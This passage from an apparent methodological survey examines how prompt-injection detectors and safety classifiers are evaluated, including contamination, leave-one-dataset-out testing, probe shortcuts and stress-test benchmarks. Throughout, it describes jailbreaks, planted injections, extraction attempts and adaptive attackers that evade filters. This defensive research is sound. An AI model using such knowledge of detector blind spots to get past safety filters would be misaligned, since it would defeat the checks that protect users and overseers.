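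A ranking can still be wrong if only one of the models has memorised the test questions. *CoEval* (2026), a proposal for generating fresh test items, includes an experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters memorised 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. Before memorising the public questions, the small model already scored 10 points lower on the fresh ones. Afterwards the gap was 26 points, so memorisation accounts for about 16 of them.

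### Ten safety classifiers on new prompts

An evaluation from November 2025 similarly tested ten openly available safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that the evaluators wrote themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The evaluators suggested that Qwen3Guard had overfitted to public benchmarks or had been trained on their prompts, but conceded that they could not prove contamination.

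One problem is the mix of prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful and 10 harmless, whereas the public pool has 800 harmful and 500 harmless ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public pool and 7% on the new prompts, a drop of over 30 points with no contamination at all. (The evaluation's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, but these counts fit the smaller total.)

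The evaluation also gives each classifier's accuracy on all harmful prompts together, so recall on each set can be calculated to within a few points. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. The evaluation leaves the tenth classifier out of its comparison of public and new prompts.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
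|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
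| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's published drop of 26 points, since its recall was poor on both sets. It explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell by between 53 and 62 points, far more than the roughly 8-point margin the evaluators give for the new set.

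Contamination is only one possible explanation for that fall. The public prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, mostly ask for harmful content openly, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. Such differences can affect error rates even among equally public prompts. Averaged over all ten classifiers, error rates were 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories but 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

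Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example from the new categories, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. In another, a user asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Many safety policies would allow both prompts, so a classifier that allows them may be marked wrong even though it applied its policy correctly.

The small drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is weak evidence of better generalisation. This classifier and LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest drop, correctly classified only 66% and 64% of harmless prompts, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard. A classifier that flags more readily will catch more harmful prompts, including new ones. Granite-Guardian's score also seems to depend heavily on formatting. It labelled only 12.5% of harmful prompts harmless, but its accuracy on them was 49.9%, apparently because many of its replies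 contained no usable label.

Unlike the image models, the classifiers ranked differently on the new data. For the nine classifiers in the table, the rank correlation between public and new results is 0.10 for accuracy and only about 0.6 for recall. Uneven contamination could cause this, but so could differences in policy and in how readily the classifiers flag content.

### What a matched replication would need

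A replication that could settle the question would draw new prompts from the old benchmark's sources and keep its collection method, harm policy and share of harmless prompts. Labellers would judge old and new prompts mixed together, without knowing which were which, much as Recht and colleagues mixed original ImageNet images into their workers' tasks. This would show whether the labellers apply the policy as the original ones did and whether the new prompts are harder.

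The researchers would then score every classifier on both sets at the same threshold and report recall and the false positive rate separately. They would need about 680 harmful prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85% at the 5% significance level, and many more to detect a smaller fall.

Attributing a drop in recall on the fresh test data to contamination would also require a classifier that had certainly not trained on the benchmark. The drop in that classifier's recall estimates the change in difficulty, and only a larger drop in another classifier suggests memorisation. Training a second copy of the clean classifier on the old prompts would show how much memorisation can add to the drop.

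Developers could search their training data for contamination. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, and searching these for the public test prompts would be more informative than the drop in score. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes such a search. Its developers checked the pre-training text for five-word sequences that also appeared in the test items, and the fine-tuning data for items with the same meaning, then rescored the model without the affected test items. The evaluation of the ten safety classifiers did not include such a search.

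As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a matched replication for safety classifiers, and public test sets are still the usual basis for comparison. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, worked with NVIDIA to compare guard models using prompts from the public datasets WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

### Why the worst case rarely appears

In the largest accuracy competition in the Kaggle study, participants made 35,247 submissions, and the public test set had 249,344 items. If they had fixed all their entries in advance, the union bound would give a margin of error of about half a percentage point. For a fully adaptive sequence of the same length, the bound gives a margin of 94 points, which is too wide to be useful. Public and private scores nonetheless stayed close, even for the top tenth of submissions.

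These results are consistent with the theory, which covers the worst case. Kaggle's participants were mostly trying to build a better classifier, and Roelofs and colleagues conclude that making real progress was easier than overfitting substantially. The similarity that Mania and colleagues measured between models further reduces the risk of overfitting. Recht and colleagues add that standard practice produces a limited range of models, since developers train them by similar methods on a fixed training set.

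That last protection is weaker for safety classifiers, because their developers choose the training data freely and a natural response to a poor benchmark score is to add examples that resemble the failures. This can improve the classifier, but it can also unintentionally put near copies of the test prompts into the training data. Safety test sets are also often small. JailbreakBench contributed only 100 harmful prompts to the evaluation above, about the size of the test sets in the outlier Kaggle competitions.

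The reassuring result about rankings is also less useful for safety classifiers. Xiao and Cheng defend their focus on order by noting that almost everyone uses leaderboards to compare models. But a company that blocks prompts automatically also needs the error rates, because they determine how much harm gets through and how many reviewers it must hire. If every filter's recall fell from 90% to 60%, the ranking would stay the same, but the best filter would miss four times as many harmful prompts as expected.

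## Experiments that leave out a whole data source

Researchers withhold an entire dataset from a safety classifier's training and then test the classifier on that dataset. They do this to estimate how the classifier will handle a source its developers never sampled, such as a new type of document or an attack nobody has collected yet. A matched replication can't show this because it draws its new prompts from the original source.

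### The procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation starts with a pool of K labelled datasets and goes through these steps:

1. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ.
2. Train the classifier on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Score it on Dᵢ.
4. Start again with a new classifier and the next dataset, until every dataset has had its turn as the test set.

In symbols,

scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on everything except Dᵢ and M is a metric such as accuracy. The procedure takes K training runs, which is cheap for probes but expensive for large guard models.

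The usual alternative is a random split, in which developers pool all the datasets before dividing them. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five random parts and test on each part after training on the other four. If the pool contains 10,000 emails from one company, each round uses about 8,000 of them for training and the rest for testing, so a classifier can score well by learning what that company's emails look like. A random split therefore estimates performance on more items from known sources, while leaving out a dataset estimates performance on a source for which the developers have no labelled examples.

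The idea predates today's safety classifiers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to examine how well pneumonia classifiers carried over from one hospital system to another (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*).

### Eighteen datasets and four language models

For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the AI security company Zenity pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts included plain requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret from a chatbot, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads. The harmless ones ranged from general questions to office emails. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a set-up, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn. His main classifiers were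 logistic regression probes on a language model's activations.

| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the gap calculated from the smallest model's AUCs is 16.9. Cross-validation is the better comparison because it uses the full pool of datasets. The ordinary held-out test sets, on which the Llama probe scored 0.997, cover only six of them.

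The six datasets with official test sets do allow a closer look at the Llama probe's accuracy:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Ordinary test set | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
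| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples, so some of each gap could come from one sample being harder than the other. For mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, the first column covers 27,728 test prompts and the second covers 10,114 prompts from the main pool. For deepset, the ordinary test set has only 116 prompts, so the accuracy measured on it has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

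When every example in a dataset has the same label, accuracy on that dataset directly gives an error rate. The probe's miss rate on mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On the Enron emails, its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, so a filter for office email would have blocked about one harmless message in six.

Results varied widely across all 17 datasets. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, but only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, though its cross-validation AUC was 0.998.

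A strict threshold lowered recall further. With the threshold set to flag 0.4% of the harmless datasets, the Llama probe caught 46% of direct harmful requests, 20% of jailbreaks and 12% of extraction attempts. These figures are probably a little optimistic, since Fomin set the threshold on the same harmless data he used to measure the false positive rate.

### Does the probe recognise the source?

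Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. For example, every mosscap prompt is harmful and comes with the same system message about a secret password. In a random split, a probe that had learned only to recognise that message would label all of mosscap correctly. The message would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has nothing to do with harm, and it would be useless on a new source.

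Fomin tested whether such shortcuts were available by training another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate using the probe's activations, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Its accuracy was 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. The source is therefore easy to identify from the activations, but this doesn't show that the safety classifier relies on it.

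To look for reliance, Fomin compared the weights in a classifier trained on all datasets with those in the classifiers trained without one of them. His coefficient retention for feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight. If the value is near zero or negative, leaving out some dataset makes the weight vanish or change sign. One feature that was much more common in harmful prompts kept only 3% of its weight without jayavibhav.

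Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, Fomin's criterion for a shortcut. In the Gemma classifier the share was 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff; the Llama share is 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look like real signs of harm.

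A feature can also have low retention even though it genuinely detects a type of attack. If only one dataset contains that type of attack, the feature will lose its weight when that dataset is removed.

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, the last on Gemma and the others on Llama:

| Remedy | Change in overall score on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a classifier that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
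| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. The second remedy is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the dataset apparently also carry some information about harm. The average combines large gains and losses. Accuracy rose 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

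Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. When he deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, its mean AUC on datasets with both labels fell by only 0.1 points. He attributes the small drop to other features taking over their role. The gap also appears on datasets with both labels. On five of these, accuracy was 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out. Part of the gap may arise because leaving out a dataset can remove the only training examples of some type of harm, so a classifier could fail on that dataset without having learned any shortcut.

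### Training on one harmful dataset

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used much narrower training data. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so source and label coincided completely. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was above 98% for all seven language models. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training: Dolly, which is harmless, and AdvBench and HarmBench, which are harmful.

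They describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on Dolly and 56 to 99 points on the two harmful datasets, where recall was between 0% and 43%.

When the harmful training data came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones, so a better threshold would not have fixed all of the errors. A plausible reason is that the probes learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions.

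Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases had an accuracy of 84% to 100% on prompts from the training sources, usually above 95%. The ordinary test was therefore easy to pass without any understanding of harm.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts.
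- GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, and the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.
- On harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, false positive rates were 40% to 80%.

The second and fourth controls are strong evidence that the probes reacted to phrasing and vocabulary. The third is harder to interpret because the probes labelled most unfamiliar text harmless, so they might have done well on any rewording. Rewording harmful prompts while keeping them harmful would have tested this, but the study does not report doing so.

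When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether prompts from four public datasets were safe, the models were right on at least 96.5% of them. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise harm and that the probes fail to use this ability. However, these benchmarks are well known and may have been in the models' training data.

### What stays in the training data

Both studies tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench and HarmBench, so their recall on these datasets can be compared:

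| Harmful training data | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| All of the study's other harmful data (*When Benchmarks Lie*) | 90.8% | 42.8% |

The variety of the training sources probably explains much of the difference, although the studies also used different classifiers and very different amounts of data. Fomin's probe for AdvBench was trained on data that included HarmBench, which looks similar to AdvBench in the model's activations. When he left out both datasets at once, recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. But more sources did not always help, since accuracy on LLMail was 9.9 points higher when he also removed the other two datasets of planted instructions from training.

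A test that leaves out less than a whole data source can give a nearly perfect score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports on a detector of attempts to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Each round left one of four attack families out of training. Mean recall on the absent family was 99.98%, with no false positives. But attacks in all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts came from a random split. The test was therefore out-of-distribution only for the attacks and did not measure false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text.

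### An attempt to make probes generalise better

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to test whether adding a short instruction could improve a probe. The instruction came after the user's message and asked the language model to classify it. They then gave the probe the activations from the end of the instruction. They used three language models and 13 datasets, nine of which contained harmful prompts.

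The design separates the reasons an added instruction might help. Some added texts contained an unrelated fact or only a request to read the message carefully. Another asked the model to sort the message into class A or class B without explaining either class. The table shows the change in AUC, in points, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
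| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Request to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

For Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the request to classify. David and Fomin also found improvements with probes that combine activations from the whole prompt, the kinds that developers use in production.

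At a false positive rate of 1%, the wording mattered much more. Naming the real classes raised the Llama probe's mean recall from 30.9% to 50.5%, while the A-or-B version lowered it by 8.4 points, although it raised AUC. With the real classes, mean recall rose from 17.8% to 42.0% for Gemma and from 30.2% to 34.7% for Qwen. Even the best of these probes, with a mean AUC of 0.936, missed about half of the harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets.

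David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap that Fomin found. They did not use the Enron emails or any of the three datasets of planted instructions from his earlier study, so their AUCs cannot be compared with the 0.912 in that study.

### Pooled scores and calibration

The AUC of 0.912 comes from ranking all 105,000 prompts together, although 17 separately trained classifiers produced the scores. Suppose one classifier scores its harmful prompts around 0.4, and another scores its harmless prompts around 0.5. Pooling counts each pairing of these harmful and harmless prompts as an error, even if each classifier separates its own prompts perfectly. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias the AUC badly when a small change in the training data changes the classifier a lot. In Fomin's study, the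 best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across individual datasets, which suggests that the scores were far from comparable.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a more specific problem with leaving out one item at a time. Leaving out a harmful item slightly lowers the share of harmful items in the training data, so the resulting classifier tends to give slightly lower scores. Leaving out a harmless item does the reverse. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, this effect alone lowered the average AUC of logistic regression to 0.23.

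Leaving out a dataset whose examples all have the same label changes the class balance much more than leaving out a single example. Without mosscap, the harmful share of Fomin's training data drops from 47% to 41%, and without Dolly it rises to 52%. His logistic regression gave the two classes equal total weight in every run, which should remove most of this bias. The 17 classifiers still differ in other ways, so some of the 8.4-point gap for Llama may come from their scores being calibrated differently.

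Calculating AUC within each dataset and averaging the results avoids the problem, but it is impossible for the 11 datasets with only one label. David and Fomin instead compared the harmful prompts in each dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. They note that differences in calibration still affect the absolute AUC values, and base their conclusions on the changes between instructions.

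Accuracy doesn't have this ranking problem, but the result still depends on how it is averaged. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 90% accuracy on 10 items and 80% on another 90. The average of the two groups is 85%, which describes a typical group, while accuracy over all 100 items is 81%, which describes a typical item. For the Llama probe, the two averages were close, at 80.6% and 81.8%.

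### The choice of datasets

The relevant sample size for predicting performance on a new source is the number of datasets, not the number of prompts. Fomin reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC, calculated as if the prompts were independent. But the Llama probe's accuracy varies across the 17 datasets with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If these datasets were a random sample of the sources a filter will meet, the mean accuracy of 80.6% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and accuracy on any one new source could be far from the mean.

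Public datasets are not a random sample. Fomin cautions that the procedure understates the problem when datasets were made by similar methods, and can understate or overstate it when they don't resemble real traffic. A dataset can also be narrower than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, notes that the published prompts for one type of attack all contain the same underlying request, and its researchers built a version with 850 different requests.

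Duplicates across datasets also weaken these experiments. Fomin found in an audit that 10.5% of items were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. Leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others, so the false positive rates on left-out datasets may be misleadingly low.

Developers can also overfit to left-out datasets by using the results to make choices. Fomin's comparison of the four language models uses the layer and position with the best accuracy on left-out datasets. For Llama, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the seven combinations he tried. Scores selected this way are validation scores, and they probably understate the gap slightly. All 13 datasets in *Prompted to Discriminate* had already appeared in his earlier study. A team that uses the procedure to make choices could keep a few more sources locked until the end, or use a stress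 set with a frozen split.

Some companies now run this procedure as a routine check. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, gives a headline F1 of 97.4% from a random split of 16 public benchmarks and adds a leave-one-dataset-out test as a diagnostic. In that test, the detector scored well below its average on one benchmark, ilion-bench. The report attributes this to the benchmark's role-playing prompts. The detector's F1 on ilion-bench was only 74.6% even when the training data included other prompts from that benchmark, so unfamiliarity was not the only difficulty.

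### Opponents who adapt

The prompts in a left-out dataset are fixed before the test, whereas someone trying to get past a filter in use can see that an attempt failed and change the next one. Fomin says that a classifier with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. He cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Goehausen and Sousa leave attackers who query the detector to future work. Measuring the risk from such attackers requires red-teamers who can keep revising their attempts against the finished classifier.

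## Stress tests with slices chosen in advance

A dataset left out of training usually differs from the training data in several ways, so if a classifier does badly on it, the cause could be the topic, length, wording or labelling of the texts. Evaluators can narrow down the cause by building a slice around one property that they expect to cause errors. They describe the slice before they see any scores on it, and report the result separately from the overall score.

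### Specifying a slice

A usable description specifies five things. The table gives an example for the chatbot filter, assuming its developers worry that it blocks harmless questions about computer security.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Discusses computer security |
| Source | Public chatbot conversations from a collection not used in training |
| Label rule | Harmless unless the text tries to override the chatbot's instructions or asks for help with an attack |
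| Error to measure | False positive rate at the threshold already chosen |
| Number of items | 1,000 harmless prompts, at most one per conversation |

Evaluators should select prompts for the slice by the property and the source, without looking at the filter's output. If they collected only prompts that the filter had wrongly flagged, its false positive rate on the slice would be 100%. A subtler mistake is to notice that several errors in a list mention passwords, and then report the error rate on password questions from the same data. Some pattern like this nearly always appears by chance, so evaluators need to confirm slices found by search on fresh data.

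The property that defines a slice can also be the format of the input. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 85.2% on ordinary prompts from WildGuardTest but only 9.8% on ATBench, a collection of logs from AI agents. A score that low means that precision or recall was below 10%, but it does not show which. Stating in advance which type of error the slice is meant to measure avoids this ambiguity.

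### What the number of items can show

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of a certain type of harmful prompt. The probability that it misses none of n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Items tested, with no errors | True error rate could still be |
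|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing that a classifier often fails takes far fewer items than showing that it rarely does. If it misses 30 of 100 prompts, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%, and most developers would want to fix the problem anywhere in that range. A slice of 100 items can expose a serious weakness, but it cannot show that a miss rate is below 1%.

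Testing more slices raises the upper confidence limit on the error rate that holds for all of them together. If a classifier makes no errors on 29 slices of 100 items each, the union bound gives a limit of 6.2% for all 29, about twice the limit for a single slice.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applies functional tests, an idea from software engineering, to hate-speech classifiers. Each test checks one ability, using cases that all have the same correct label. The researchers listed 59 candidate abilities, drawing on earlier studies and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees were concerned, for example, that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it.

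The final suite has 29 tests, of which 18 contain hateful text and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one, so "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". The researchers left out abilities that require context beyond a single English text, and those where people disagree about the right label, such as recognising hateful humour.

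Most cases come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators judged each of the 3,901 cases. Fewer than four agreed with the intended label on 22 cases, so the researchers dropped these and every other case from the same templates. This left 3,728 cases, with 30 to 189 in each test.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial classifiers, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) and SiftNinja (from Two Hat). They also tested two copies of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on different collections of tweets, the Davidson and Founta datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

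| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful (2,563) | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless (1,165) | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Harmless: negated hate (133) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: quotes hate to condemn it (173) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Template cases about women (421) | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Template cases about disabled people (421) | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |

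Perspective had the highest overall accuracy, but it flagged 96% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja got nearly all of these right only because it flagged little text overall, and only 9% of the hateful cases. A good score on a harmless slice therefore means little without a score on similar harmful text.

On held-out tweets from their own datasets, the two BERT classifiers had almost the same macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), 70.8% and 70.3%. Yet one did much worse on cases about women and the other on cases about disabled people. Since the two share an architecture, Röttger and colleagues say the training data is the likely reason.

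The number of cases overstates the evidence because many cases share a template. Perspective caught all 133 direct threats, which would limit its true miss rate to 2.2% if the cases were independent. But each template produces seven cases, one per group, so the 133 cases probably come from only 19 templates. Perspective's accuracy was almost identical for all seven groups, which suggests that it usually treats the seven versions of a sentence alike. With 19 independent items, the limit rises to 14.6%.

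*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) is a later version for ten other languages, written by native speakers. It has 27 tests for each language except Mandarin, which has 25. It omits the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that the suite has 36,582 cases.

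Newer classifiers do better on the original English suite. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) measured a macro F1 of 84% for Llama Guard and 80% for OpenAI's moderation service, but only 49% for ShieldGemma. Each score covers the whole suite, so it does not show whether the classifier still flags negated hate.

### CivilComments in WILDS

Röttger and colleagues wrote their test cases by hand, whereas CivilComments consists of about 450,000 real comments on online articles. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of how well models perform when test data differs from training data. Each comment is labeled as toxic or non-toxic and for mentions of eight groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each group with each toxicity label gives 16 slices, which overlap because a comment can mention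 more than one group.

WILDS scores classifiers on this dataset mainly by their accuracy on the worst slice. With standard training, a small language model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in the worst slice. The classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* did worst on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, labelling 56% of them toxic.

The training data include comments about all eight groups, so these slices are not out-of-distribution, although some combinations of group and label are rare. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error on the worst-performing group, raised worst-slice accuracy to 70.0%. Two other methods reached about 66%, but the WILDS paper attributes those gains to drawing the rare comments more often during training.

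Part of the gap between 92.2% and 56.0% may exist because some comments are harder to judge than others, regardless of rarity. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a classifier trained on plenty of comments from the weak slice. WILDS makes a similar comparison for several of its other datasets, but the groups in CivilComments were too small for it.

The lowest of several slice scores is partly due to chance, as is the highest score among 100 candidates. If a classifier's true accuracy were 60% on each of 16 separate slices of 500 comments, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 56%. This matters less in CivilComments because its test set has 133,782 comments.

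Later papers specify the slices differently, which affects the errors a test can reveal. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) takes the lowest accuracy over the 16 slices, while *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes only eight, one per group. Without the division by label, a low error rate on toxic comments about a group can mask a high error rate on non-toxic ones, or the reverse.

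Results for standard training also vary. The WILDS figure is 56.0%, but *Okapi* (2022) lists 66.6% from an earlier study and 68.5% from its own run. Okapi's method scored 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, so its 1.2-point improvement over that baseline is too small to distinguish from chance.

Ranking methods by worst-slice accuracy instead of average accuracy can reverse their order. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), standard training had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest accuracy on the worst slice.

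### How PIDS-Bench is built

Among the most detailed recent examples is a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, covering users' own attempts to override a model's instructions as well as planted text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, combined an ordinary division into training, validation and test data with five stress sets:

| Part | Items | Share harmful | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 27,093 | 53% | Fitting the detectors |
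| Validation | 3,989 | 51% | Choosing checkpoints and thresholds |
| Test | 3,918 | 53% | Errors on familiar sources |
| Hard harmless | 1,472 | 0% | False alarms on security-related text |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 | 100% | Misses when an attack has altered characters |
| Balanced attack types | 2,297 | 48% | Misses for each of six types of attack |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | 50% | Both errors on medical, legal, financial and code-related text |
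| Structural shift | 1,998 | 50% | Both errors after a change of format |

The obfuscated and balanced sets reuse 2,693 items from the test set, so the benchmark has 40,479 distinct prompts instead of the 43,172 that the table adds up to.

GPT-4o mini produced many of the prompts by paraphrasing a smaller number of originals. Shire and Kim treated each original and its variants as a family, and assigned whole families to training, validation or test. If they had split individual prompts at random, with families of four and 77% of items in training, about 99% of test items would have had at least one family member in the training set. Comparing hashes would not reveal this overlap, because a paraphrase has a different hash from its original.

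Splitting the data by family does not remove everything that the training and test sets share. The same model wrote the paraphrased attacks in both sets, so they have a common style. The best detector had an F1 of 99.7% on the test items that came from templates and 98.3% on the rest.

The hard harmless set has two parts. Shire and Kim took the 872 external prompts from three public collections of instructions and conversations, selecting them by topic and not by whether a detector had flagged them. They wrote the 600 curated prompts in eight categories, including security education, guardrail design and role-play. None contains a request to ignore a model's instructions, but many contain the vocabulary of attacks.

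Shire and Kim checked the labels on a sample of 200. The first author judged 197 to be harmless, and a second annotator, who could not see those judgements, agreed on all but one of the 200. They report this single disagreement as a label error rate of 0.5%, but it is a rate of disagreement between two people. The first author's count of three doubtful labels in 200 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. Even that could explain only a small part of the false positive rates below.

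Shire and Kim made the files public and froze them by publishing a SHA-256 checksum, a type of hash, for each one. One source's licence forbids republishing its text, so the release contains only a hash for each of 664 prompts. A script finds the matching text in a licensed copy of the source, and it recovered all 664.

### High F1 and many false alarms

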